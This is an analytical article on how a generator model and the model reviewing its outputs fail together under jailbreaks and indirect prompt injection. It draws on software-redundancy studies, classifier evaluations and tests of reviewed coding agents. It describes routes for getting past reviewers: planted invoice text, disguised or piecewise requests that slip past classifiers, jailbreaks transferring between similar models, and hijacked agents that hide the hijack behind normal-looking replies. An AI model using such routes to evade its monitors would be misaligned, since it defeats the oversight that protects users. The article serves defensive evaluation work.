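# Correlated failures between a language model and the model that reviews its outputs under adversarial inputs

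## Generators, reviewers and the assumption that they fail separately

Companies that offer language models to the public, or let them operate other software, often have a second model check the first one's answers or proposed actions before they take effect. The first model is the generator, and the second, which returns a verdict, is the reviewer. Their failures are correlated when both go wrong on the same cases more often than they would if their failures were independent. People who estimate a reviewer's value usually assume this independence.

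### One request, followed through

In a chat service, a user might ask which household cleaners give off poisonous gas when mixed. The generator drafts an answer. The service holds the draft and sends it to the reviewer, usually with the user's question and a written policy on what the service may say. The reviewer returns a yes or no, or a score that the service compares with a threshold. Ordinary code then delivers the draft or replaces it with a refusal.

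A miss is a harmful draft that the reviewer passes, and a false alarm is a harmless one that it flags, such as a plain warning about bleach. A joint failure occurs when the generator writes something harmful and the reviewer passes it, or when two checks miss the same case.

The generator can also be an agent, which is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a payment system. For example, a user might ask an agent to pay the invoices in a mailbox. The agent reads the messages and attachments, then proposes a bank transfer as a command with an amount and an account number. The surrounding software holds the command. A rule layer (fixed patterns or permissions, with no language model in it) might reject any transfer above a limit. The reviewer then reads the command, with or without the messages that led to it, and allows the transfer, blocks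 it or escalates it to a person.

The transfer is harder to judge than the chat answer. A reviewer can tell from the text alone that a recipe for poison gas is harmful, but a $4,000 transfer looks the same whether the account belongs to the supplier or to a thief, so the reviewer has to compare the transfer with what the user wanted.

Both systems will sometimes fail on ordinary inputs. An adversarial input is text or other content written to make a model break its rules or its user's instructions. In a jailbreak, the user writes the input to get forbidden output. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material that the model reads while it works, such as a web page, a file or one of those invoices. These instructions could harm the user by making the agent propose a transfer to the third party's account.

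### The multiplication argument

The usual argument for a second check is that if each check fails on 10% of hostile cases, and they fail independently, both will fail on only 1%. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, cite practical guidance that recommends stacking safeguards around language models on the grounds that the safeguards' mistakes are probably uncorrelated. They found no earlier measurement of that correlation for any pair of safeguards. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, give an earlier example of the same arithmetic, in which two programs that each fail once in a thousand demands form a system that fails once in a million. They describe claims of independent failure as "hard to justify and rarely (if ever) correct".

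For two failure records kept on the same cases, the true joint rate is

$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_1p_2 + \phi\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the separate failure rates and $\phi$ (phi) is the correlation between the two yes-or-no records. Phi is 0 when the failures are unrelated, 1 when they coincide on every case, and negative when one check tends to catch what the other lets through. The formula is an identity. It holds whatever caused the failures, and plain multiplication is the special case in which phi is 0.

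If phi is 0.4, a round figure for illustration, the product is still 0.01, but the second term adds 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.036. The joint rate is then 4.6%, nearly five times the 1% expected if the checks failed independently. When the first check fails, the second now fails 46% of the time instead of 10%. The second check is still worth having, since it cuts the failures that get through from 10% to 4.6%. As Alotaibi and Ahmed note, it helps whenever it blocks anything that the first admits.

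For a given correlation between failures, assuming independence underestimates joint failures by a larger factor as the checks get better. If two programs each fail once in a thousand demands and their failures have a phi coefficient of 0.4, they fail together about 401 times in a million, whereas multiplying their failure rates predicts one. A modest phi is also weak evidence of independence by itself, because phi can reach 1 only if the two failure rates are equal. With rates of 10% and 1%, it cannot exceed about 0.30, even if the better check fails only when the other does.

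A reviewer can miss a harmful output only when the generator produces one, so requests that the generator handled safely provide no data on the reviewer's misses. The rate at which both fail always equals the generator's failure rate times the conditional miss rate, which is the share of the generator's harmful outputs that the reviewer passes. The independence assumption enters when someone estimates the conditional miss rate from other data, such as the reviewer's score on a public collection of harmful texts written by a different model.

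### Programs written apart that failed together

Software engineers had this argument in the 1980s over N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program from one specification, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority output. The hope was that the teams would make mistakes independently of each other. Knight and Leveson tested this statistically in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (January 1986).

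Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 programs, nine at one and eighteen at the other, and told them not to discuss the work. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. It first had to pass 200 random acceptance tests, which were different for each program so that a common set would not filter out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared 241 output values per input with those of a reference program.

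Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, including six that never failed. Yet two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the failures were independent, the individual failure rates in the paper would imply about 127 such inputs. The observed count is roughly ten times that, or about 100 standard deviations above it. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

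Four programmers made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is valid in exact arithmetic but goes wrong in borderline cases at limited precision. More than one programmer, when testing whether three points lie on a line, remembered the angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs, and every common fault found in the preliminary analysis appeared in programs from both universities. Knight and Leveson thought the cause may be that some parts of a problem are simply harder than others, rather than the specification, which an earlier project had already debugged. Their programmers gave surprisingly similar answers when asked what they had found most difficult.

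The experiment used versions of one small program, and most of the programmers were students with under a year of outside programming experience. Proponents of the method attacked the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, by Knight and Leveson, accused them of misstating it. The 1986 paper did not claim that redundancy is useless, and its data show a benefit. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that majority votes among three of the programs were on average ten times as reliable as single programs, though some trios did worse than some single programs.

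Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with coding agents as the programmers. They combined five agent systems, 23 language models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, gave each the original specification, and kept the 48 programs that passed 200 acceptance tests. Of these, 27 never failed on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently.

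That is 3.7 times the predicted 115, a lower ratio than in 1986, but the two ratios are not fairly comparable. One poor program failed 10,469 times, and chance overlaps with its failures make up most of the prediction. Among the 13 Pascal programs alone, the count was 419 against a prediction of 2.7.

Most of the failures came from the specification's test of whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. Programs often failed on the same inputs even when they came from different agent systems or were written in different programming languages. Of the 158 pairs from different agent systems in which both programs failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

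Voting helped here too. The average number of failures per million fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for trios, and the worst trio failed 419 times, against 10,469 for the worst single program. But 419 is also the number of inputs on which programs within each language failed together, so voting removed the mistakes unique to single programs but not the one they shared.

This applies fairly directly to two checks that read the same item. It is more of an analogy for a generator and its reviewer, because the programs all did the same job and a reviewer does a different one. Even so, Ron and colleagues list shared training text and overlapping model lineages among the influences common to their agents.

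### Difficulty is enough

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) shows why removing shared mistakes is not enough to prevent correlated failures. If some inputs are harder than others, components that fail independently on each input can still fail together more often overall than independence would predict.

They imagine the whole population of programs that people might write to one specification. For each input $x$, let $\theta(x)$ be the share of that population that fails on it. This is the difficulty of the input. Two programs drawn at random both fail on $x$ with probability $\theta(x)^2$, which is ordinary multiplication. Over all inputs, however, the joint rate is the average of the squares, and that always equals the square of the average plus the variance:

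$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input that actually occurs is equally hard.

Suppose two checks screen the same harmful cases, half of them easy and half hard, and their outcomes on any given case are independent.

| Cases | Each check misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 1% | 0.01% |
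| Hard half | 39% | 15.2% |
| All cases | 20% | 7.6% |

Multiplying the averages gives 20% × 20% = 4%, little more than half the true figure. This is too low because when the first check misses a case, the odds are 39 to 1 that the case came from the hard half, so the second check will miss it 38% of the time instead of 20%. Phi for the whole stream is about 0.23, although neither check influences the other.

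A low failure rate does not protect against correlated failures. Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical population of programs that fail on average twice in ten thousand inputs, with a few inputs much harder than the rest. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote among five of them would bring the failure rate below one in a billion. Under Eckhardt and Lee's model, it would take seventeen. They had to invent the spread of difficulty because nobody had measured it.

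The positive variance depends on both components coming from the same population. Littlewood and colleagues describe a later extension, by Littlewood and Miller, in which two components are built by different methods and each input has a separate difficulty for each component. The extra term is then the covariance of the two difficulties, which can be zero, or negative if the inputs that are hard for one component are easy for the other. Positive correlation is therefore not inevitable, but anyone who claims that two components fail independently has to show it, and separate development is not enough evidence.

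### When somebody chooses the cases

Eckhardt and Lee assume that inputs arrive by chance from a fixed distribution, and both experiments drew theirs at random. Under those conditions, a shared weakness does damage only as often as inputs happen to trigger it. The 2026 programs failed together on 429 inputs in a million, so an ordinary user might never encounter one, but someone who knew about the wrong circle could construct a failing input every time.

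If an adversary likewise sends only cases from the hard half of the table above, each check misses 39% of them and both miss 15.2%, almost four times what the original averages predicted. Phi is now zero because all the cases are equally hard, so the checks fail independently and multiplying their miss rates gives the correct joint rate (0.39 × 0.39 = 0.152). Protection is still worse than before, because the 20% miss rate in the first calculation was an average that included easier cases, which the adversary no longer sends. A low phi on a set of attacks is therefore little reassurance until one has also looked at the two failure rates.

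Real inputs also vary in difficulty by more than two levels. An attacker who can try repeatedly will discard the inputs that the checks catch and build on those they let through. This is called an adaptive attack because the attacker revises it against the particular defence in place. It moves the relevant figure from the average over all cases towards the worst case the attacker can find. How close it gets depends on how much effort the attacker can make and on whether the inputs that defeat one check also defeat the other.

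Littlewood and Strigini applied the difficulty model to pairs of intrusion detectors (programs that watch a computer network for attacks). They thought probabilities were still useful under deliberate attack, since the defender does not know what will come next. But they asked for miss rates by type of attack and condition of use, because the attackers control the mix. A defender who knows that the checks are independent within each half can work out the joint rate for any mixture from the 1% and 39% miss rates, but not from the 20% average alone.

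## How one hostile input can defeat both models

An attacker has to get one model to produce a harmful output and another to approve it, but often has only one place to put text, such as the chat box or a document that an agent will open. That text can affect the reviewer's verdict in three ways. The reviewer may read it too, the generator may pass on part of it in its output, or both models may misjudge the case for the same reasons. These need different remedies, but a joint failure rate doesn't show which one occurred.

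### Three routes to a joint failure

In the earlier example of an invoice with planted instructions, the attack can take the shared-text route if the service shows the reviewer the invoice along with the proposed transfer. The reviewer then reads the planted instructions too, and they may change its verdict as they changed the agent's behaviour.

In the relayed-text route, the reviewer sees only what the agent wrote, so the planted text cannot reach it directly. But the agent is already following the attacker's instructions, so its output may include an invented justification for the transfer, a copy of the hostile text, or wording that hides the transfer's purpose.

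An input can exploit a blind spot that both models share without containing any text aimed at the reviewer. For example, an invoice might contain only a new account number and a polite note about a change of bank. An agent that has not learned to distrust such notes will propose the payment, and a reviewer with similar training may fail to flag it.

A tester can distinguish these routes by keeping the proposed transfer fixed and changing what the reviewer reads, or which reviewer reads it.

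| Route | Remove the planted text from the reviewer's copy of the invoice | Remove the agent's explanation and leave the bare command | Use a reviewer with different training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared text | Misses fall | No change | Misses fall if the new reviewer resists the text |
| Relayed text | No change | Misses fall | Misses fall if the new reviewer resists the text |
| Shared blind spot | No change | No change | Misses fall if the new reviewer has different gaps |

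The tester should clean the invoice rather than withhold it, because withholding it would also remove the evidence that the account number is wrong. An attack can also use more than one route, so closing one may have little effect.

The routes should also cause misses in different situations. Relayed text exists only after the generator has failed, so tests that use a public collection of harmful texts will never include it. A shared blind spot should cause misses on both ordinary and hostile inputs, and more misses when the two models are more alike.

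### When the reviewer reads the hostile text

A language model that reviews outputs receives its instructions and the material it judges as one stream of text, as the generator does. *Same Model, Different Hat* (McCauley and Schulz, 2025), written for the security vendor HiddenLayer, reported that one hostile input could compromise both a model and a safety judge built on the same type of model.

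*Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 indirect prompt injection attempts against 13 leading models. Every model failed at least once. The models were working as agents, so the result doesn't measure how often reviewers fail. A reviewer usually has no tools for an attacker to misuse, but the attacker only needs to change its verdict. Anyone who builds a reviewer on one of those models should at least assume that some text will mislead it.

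The attackers in that competition also had to keep the user from noticing the hijack. An agent that carries out a planted instruction and then returns a normal-looking reply gives a misleading output to whoever checks it. This is the relayed-text route with a person, rather than a model, as the reader.

Hostile text can also make a reviewer stop reviewing. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten openly available guard models, with one to nine billion parameters, on 1,445 prompts. Guard models are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Two of the ten sometimes answered the prompt instead of labelling it. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of its responses and IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%. Some answers contained material the guards should have blocked, including disinformation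 articles and scripts for deceiving people.

Young thinks this happens because developers made these guards from general chat models, and some prompts bring back the original behaviour. He found the cases with an automatic search for long conversational replies and checked only a sample by hand, so the percentages are approximate.

Young describes the failure as turning a defence into a means of attack. That seems too strong for most systems, because the user never sees what the guard writes. The effect depends on the code that reads the guard's output. If the code blocks a draft only when it finds the word "unsafe", a guard that writes an essay instead of a verdict has in effect approved the draft. If the code requires an explicit "safe", the same essay blocks the draft, and the worst result is a false alarm.

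### Classifiers before and after the generator

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, reports results for a design that keeps the user's text away from one of its reviewers. The design puts one classifier before the generator and another after it. Both are language models trained on synthetic examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The input classifier reads the prompt. The output classifier reads only the reply, scores it as each new token (a word or part of a word) appears, and stops the reply if the score passes a threshold.

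The output classifier never reads the prompt, so the user cannot address it directly, but the user can ask the generator to reply in a code that the classifier will not recognise. Sharma and colleagues anticipated this and trained the input classifier to block prompts that try to set up such a code. The output classifier therefore depends on the input classifier to stop attacks that would reach it through the generator's reply.

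Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts, including some meant to evade classifiers, for automated tests of the design on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time without classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them, according to *Anthropic develops robust defense against universal jailbreaks*, a summary on DeepLearning.AI's forum. These rates suggest that about 5% of the attacks that would have defeated the generator also got past both classifiers. The classifiers increased computation by 23.7% and refusals of real users' requests by 0.38 percentage points.

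Human attackers had difficulty too. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an earlier prototype, which refused far more harmless requests. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most forbidden questions in a subject. After an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody had got answers to all ten target questions that were even half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The team found that one apparent success depended on a fault in the surrounding software, which had let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier flagged the reply. Anthropic later reported that its bug bounty programme had produced one universal jailbreak.

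*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that got past all three models. The harmful request reached the input classifier in pieces scattered through innocent material, and the generator put the pieces together. Its answer then reached the output classifier in a disguised form that could be hard to decipher without the prompt. To get past the output classifier, the attackers only had to make the generator write something that the output classifier could not interpret.

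Disguising an answer usually makes it worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, using two attacks that disguise the model's answers. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. The attacker therefore gets past the reviewer but receives a less reliable answer. Cunningham and colleagues take the difference between the two results as a sign that better disguises are possible.

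To fix this, they had the classifier read the reply together with the prompt. They compared systems by counting high-risk vulnerabilities, which they defined as attacks that obtained sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries by attackers | Rate per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 |
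| One classifier that reads both sides | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 |
| Cheap classifier first, stronger one for suspicious cases | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier together | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 |

The probe in the last system is a simple formula that scores the generator's activations, the numbers it computes while writing. Anthropic says this system adds about 1% to the computation required.

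These rates are not comparable with the fall from 86% to 4.4%, because the table includes no system without classifiers and counts strategies discovered per query rather than successful attempts. The counts are also small. At the first system's rate, the expected number of vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries is between three and four, and chance would produce one or none about 12% of the time. Pooling the three later systems gives firmer evidence. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the first system's rate. The guarded model also changed between tests, though Cunningham and colleagues expect this to matter less than the classifiers. Skilled attackers working outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the third system.

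Showing the reviewer the user's prompt makes harmful outputs harder to disguise, but it exposes the reviewer to any hostile text in the prompt. In these tests, the benefit outweighed the risk. Withholding hostile text from the reviewer, the obvious defence against attacks through shared text, can therefore make attacks through relayed text easier.

### Failing for the same reasons

Even if nothing in the input addresses the reviewer, the two models can fail together because they are alike. The closest evidence comes from research on whether jailbreaks transfer between models. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) defines transferability as the ability of a jailbreak made for one model to produce harmful behaviour in another, even if their designs or training data differ. The paper cites early work in which prompts made for two open models, Vicuna and Guanaco,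 succeeded more than 45% of the time on GPT-4 and Claude 1, and more than 85% of the time on GPT-3.5. Those models are now several generations old. In the paper's own example, one prompt drew unsafe responses from both a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and another model less than a five-hundredth of its size.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, investigated why some attacks transfer between models and others do not. They tested 20 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with between 0.5 and 70 billion parameters, on the same 10,329 hostile prompts, made by applying 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests. Each model answered every prompt ten times, and another language model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how harmful and useful it was. They defined a jailbreak's strength on a model as the average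 of the ten scores, and counted the jailbreak as a success if the highest score was at least 0.5.

They measured how alike two models are with 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they looked at a model's internal activations, found the 100 other prompts that it represented most similarly, and recorded a link to each. If $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the sets of links for two models, their similarity is

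$$m = \frac{|G_1 \cap G_2|}{|G_1 \cup G_2|}$$

which is the number of links that both models have, divided by the number that at least one has. Using harmless prompts keeps the measure from simply picking up whether both models have learned to refuse the same things.

For each pair of models, Angell and colleagues checked how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on the other. It predicted success well in every highly similar pair. Results were mixed for less similar pairs, but in some of them strong jailbreaks transferred just as reliably. This gives reason to expect shared failures in highly similar models, but low similarity is not good evidence that a pair will avoid them.

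To test whether the correlation between similarity and transfer was causal, Angell and colleagues also changed how similar the models were. In each of three pairs of models drawn from different families, they trained one model to imitate the other's answers to 52,000 harmless requests. The training data also included the imitating model's own refusals of harmful requests, to preserve its safety training, but none of the other model's responses to such requests. In the pair that changed most, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. After this training, jailbreaks that were strong on the imitating model succeeded more often on the model it had imitated in all three pairs.

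Training a reviewer on the generator's outputs, even harmless ones, may therefore make it more similar to the generator in ways that attacks exploit. Angell and colleagues did not test this. Both models in their experiments were asked to answer the request, whereas a reviewer judges an existing answer and may recognise a recipe for poison even if the same prompt would have made it write one. They recommend external classifiers as a defence. Their results are a reason to look for shared failures between similar models, but they do not show how common those failures will be.

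Young's study of guard models gives some idea of how reviewers fail together. He tested the guards on prompts from public collections and on 145 new prompts he wrote for the study. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate guard overall, got 91.0% of the public prompts right but only 33.8% of the new ones. Many of the new prompts presented a harmful request as ordinary business or research. Young suspects that some guards had been trained on the public prompts, but says he cannot prove it.

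The unseen prompts were also nearly all harmful, while the public set contained hundreds of harmless ones, which a permissive guard gets right by passing everything. This difference in mix matters little for Qwen3Guard, which was right on 91.2% of harmless prompts and so must have caught about 91% of the harmful public ones too. The mix accounts for most of the drop in accuracy for Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B, from 51.1% to 24.8%, since that guard caught only 21.8% of the harmful prompts in the whole collection.

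Some labels are also questionable. One unseen prompt that Young prints as an example is only a question about what security mechanisms protect against social engineering, so a guard that allows it has arguably made no mistake.

Young also found 291 prompts that at least seven of the ten guards got wrong, most of them role-playing jailbreaks or requests framed as research. If each guard had erred independently, at its own overall rate on harmful prompts, about 140 prompts, roughly half as many, would have defeated seven or more. Variation in difficulty among the prompts can alone produce this excess, as Eckhardt and Lee's model implies, even if the guards had not learned the same mistake. The estimate of 140 is rough because Young's prompt counts by source add up to 1,545 instead of 1,445. Young ran the guards without a generator, so he measured how much reviewers' errors overlap, as Alotaibi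 and Ahmed did for layered safeguards, but not how often a reviewer fails along with the model it checks.

Two reviewers trained on the same kind of data can still fail on different inputs. Cunningham and colleagues compared how two external classifiers and a probe, which reads the generator's activations instead of the text, scored recorded jailbreak attempts. All three had learned from the same kind of examples, but the probe agreed less closely with an external classifier than the two classifiers agreed with each other. Averaging the probe's score with a classifier's also stopped more attacks than averaging the two classifiers' scores. Reading activations may let the probe pick up different signs of harm.

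### What happened when attackers targeted reviewed agents

The most direct comparison of an agent with and without a reviewer comes from coding agents, which write programs and run commands on a user's computer. Two widely used coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, each have a mode in which a model, rather than the user, decides whether to approve risky actions. OpenAI calls this mode Auto-review, and Anthropic calls it auto mode.

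Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which an outside company, Trajectory Labs, prepared 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios and ran each ten times. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm in real use, such as fraud or the theft of private data.

| Agent | Success without a reviewing mode | Success with a reviewing mode |
|---|---|---|
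| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the percentages correspond to 137 and 42 successes in 720 runs. This suggests that about 31% of the attacks that defeated the agent (42 of 137) also got past the review.

The 31% only approximates the conditional miss rate, because the two numbers come from separate runs and the agent may have behaved differently in each. A run can also contain several verdicts, because Codex gives the agent the reviewer's reason for rejecting an action and lets it look for another way to continue.

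Switching from Full Access mode to Auto-review adds a sandbox as well as a reviewer. In Full Access mode, the local software does not restrict the agent. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the reviewing mode runs the agent in a sandbox that limits the files and network connections it can use, and the reviewer reads only requests to go beyond those limits. The reviewer's own miss rate would be higher than 31% if the sandbox stopped some attacks without the reviewer's help, and lower if some attacks succeeded inside the sandbox without reaching the reviewer. The published figures do not separate the sandbox's effect from the reviewer's.

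The ratio is also uncertain because of sampling error. If all the runs were independent, its 95% interval would be about 22% to 43%. The interval is probably wider, because repeated runs of one scenario are unlikely to be independent and as few as five scenarios could account for all 42 successes.

Anthropic commissioned and published the test, and the result favours its product over a competitor's. Both agents used browser tools built by Trajectory Labs, without the protections in the two companies' own browser extensions. The test covered the versions available on 17 July 2026. Anthropic notes that OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the results came out, so the 31% miss rate may not apply to the current reviewer.

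Trajectory Labs had also optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, which is not among the models in the results. Every tested model therefore faced transferred attacks, and an attacker who revised them against GPT-5.6 Sol and its reviewer might have done considerably better. Angell and colleagues' findings suggest that attacks developed against one Claude model should transfer more easily to other Claude models than to an OpenAI model. The opposite happened, perhaps because the newer Claude models were much more resistant to this kind of attack, however similar they are to the older one.

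OpenAI's reviewer had a much lower miss rate in the company's own tests. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that the reviewer rejected 99.3% of synthetic prompt injection cases involving remote code execution, stolen secrets or uploads to outside servers. The rate fell to 90.2% when they included other categories, such as destructive deletion and data tampering, though they considered most of the additional misses not serious enough to block.

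Applied to the 137 attacks that succeeded without review, those rates predict about one success with review, or about 13 at the lower detection rate. Trajectory Labs observed 42. Correlated failures between the two models would produce a gap like this, but the comparison cannot establish that they did, because OpenAI used different attacks, published its figures in April, and may have changed the reviewer by July. Some of the 42 attacks may also have bypassed the reviewer. In an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and went unreviewed.

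In their own attack tests, Trębacz and colleagues found cases where they could mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and they do not expect systems of this kind to provide guarantees. OpenAI similarly warns users about mistakes in adversarial situations.

The result for Claude looks better but is weaker evidence about the reviewer. An average success rate of 0.09% over three models and 720 runs each would be about two successes in 2,160 runs, so the reviewer had almost nothing to catch. If it had approved every action, and the agents had behaved as they did without it, the chance of seeing no successful attacks would still have been about 13%. Auto mode also scans what the agent reads and warns the agent about suspected injections, so any improvement might have come from the agent instead of the reviewer.

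The 0.09% applies only to these attacks. VentureBeat reports that in tests Anthropic published in May 2026, attackers hijacked Anthropic's newest model in a browser 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged. The model and test were different, but the result shows how much the rate can depend on the attacks. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, advises adaptive tests for agent hijacking because attackers can find new weaknesses in systems that resist known attacks.

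Another exercise in the same article gives a better measure of Claude Code's reviewer. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, so the reviewer had to judge harmful actions whether or not Claude would have proposed them. The reviewer missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the stronger version caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. In a separate study, researchers replaced ordinary commands with dangerous ones, and the reviewer allowed 11% of the replacements.

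These figures show that the reviewer catches most harmful actions. They do not measure how often both models fail together, because the harmful actions did not come from a Claude model that an attacker had misled.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. Later that month, in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, he described an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who claims that it works 80% of the time. The agent ran harmful code during what looked like ordinary work, and the reviewer allowed it. Willison added, after a reader pointed it out, that the agent never followed a planted instruction. The case therefore fits the shared-blind-spot route, since both models misjudged the situation without any text telling them to. In a few runs the agent noticed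 the harmful program and tried to stop it, but the reviewer blocked the command that would have done so.

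## Designing a test of joint failure

To measure how often a generator and its reviewer fail together, a tester has to record what both did on the same case. "The same case" can be defined in several ways, because an attacker who revises an attack against each defence will send different text to each. The tester could compare results for the same harmful request, for the same text, or for the system as a whole.

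### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

Alotaibi and Ahmed define a separate quantity for each of these comparisons.

| Quantity | What the tester does | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour-level co-vulnerability | Attacks each defence separately, with prompts made for that defence | Can an attacker get the same harmful behaviours past each defence? |
| Prompt-level co-failure | Sends the same prompts to both defences | Do both fail on the same input? |
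| Assembled-stack residual | Attacks the complete system with every defence running | What does an attacker achieve against the real system? |

In an invented example, a tester has ten harmful requests and two checks, one that blocks odd-looking text and one that blocks harmful meaning. An attacker targeting one check at a time gets past the text check on eight requests and past the meaning check on the same eight. The tester sends all sixteen successful prompts to both checks, and each prompt defeats only the check it was made for. The attacker then targets both checks at once and defeats both with a single prompt on five of the ten requests.

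The joint failure rate is 80% when counted by behaviour, 0% when counted by prompt and 50% for the assembled system. The 50% can't be predicted from either of the other figures because it depends on whether any prompts defeat both checks and whether the attacker finds them. Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge that an earlier version of their paper compared behaviours but described defences that "fail on the same inputs".

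The phi formula gives a running system's joint failure rate only if both records come from the same inputs and the checks run in parallel. If one check rewrites the prompt, the next one receives the rewritten version instead of the original.

### Seven safeguards and a baseline with none

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured all three quantities for seven safeguards. Their main target was Vicuna-7B-v1.5, an older open model that is easy to jailbreak. They chose a weak target because a tester can study correlated failures only in defences that sometimes fail. They repeated the work on Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses much more readily.

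They used 100 harmful behaviours from a public collection and two automated attacks that took account of the safeguard they faced. The first recombined sentences from a fixed pool, and the second used a language model that rewrote its prompts after reading the target's replies. They ran each attack three times from independent starting points, and an automated grader decided whether each reply was harmful. These are the success rates on Vicuna:

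| Safeguard | How it works | First attack | Second attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 22% |
| Guard model | A language model classifies the prompt and the reply | 3% | 19% |
| Perturbation aggregator | Sends several altered copies of the prompt and follows the majority response | 65% | 19% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks text that the target model finds improbable | 72% | 24% |
| Middle-layer probe | Scores activations halfway through the target | 73% | 21% |
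| Token-anomaly statistic | Blocks unusual text without using a model | 74% | 24% |
| Early-layer probe | Scores activations near the target's input | 75% | 21% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | Adds instructions that encourage refusal | 75% | 7% |

Alotaibi and Ahmed set a baseline for interpreting the correlations between safeguards by comparing the three runs of the first attack on Vicuna with no safeguard. The runs succeeded on many of the same behaviours, with phi values of 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564, an average of 0.620. Because there was no safeguard, this agreement had to come from the behaviours, the target, the attack and the grader.

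The 15 pairs of safeguards that exclude the guard model had phi values between 0.488 and 0.646. Five pairs exceeded the baseline, by at most 0.026, but the three baseline values differed from each other by as much as 0.094, so no pair was clearly more correlated than two attacks on an unprotected model. No pair had exceeded the baseline after two runs, so the count of five depended on the third run.

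This doesn't show that the safeguards failed independently. The baseline is also close to the highest phi the test could detect, because two records can hardly match each other more closely than each matches a repeat of itself. Most of these safeguards did almost nothing against the first attack, so comparing two of them was much like attacking the bare model twice. A phi well below the baseline would have been more informative, provided both safeguards failed often enough to measure it.

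The six pairs that include the guard had phi values of only 0.014 to 0.110, but the guard failed too rarely for these to mean much. The guard failed on 3% of cases and the likelihood filter on 72%, and their phi of 0.110 is about the highest possible with failure rates so far apart.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also checked how much of the correlation came from difficulty, which they measured by how often the attack obtained each behaviour with no safeguard. Adjusting for difficulty reduced the average phi of the 15 pairs that excluded the guard from 0.585 to 0.171, a fall of 71%. Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts such a reduction. It was this large partly because these safeguards had little effect, and a behaviour's success rate against an ineffective safeguard is nearly the same as with none. The reduction was 48% under the second attack and 34% on Llama-2.

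### The same prompts, then the whole system

For the prompt-level test, Alotaibi and Ahmed gave every safeguard the same 800 prompts, 100 from each of the seven defended searches and 100 from the undefended one. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe had a phi of 1 with each other because neither blocked any prompts. Each also had a phi of 1 with the unprotected model, which made it clear that their perfect correlation came from inaction and was not evidence of a shared blind spot.

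On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but nearly all of those would have failed to elicit harmful outputs anyway. As a result, its record still had a phi of 0.965 with the record for no safeguard. A tester should therefore count a reviewer's catches only among harmful outputs.

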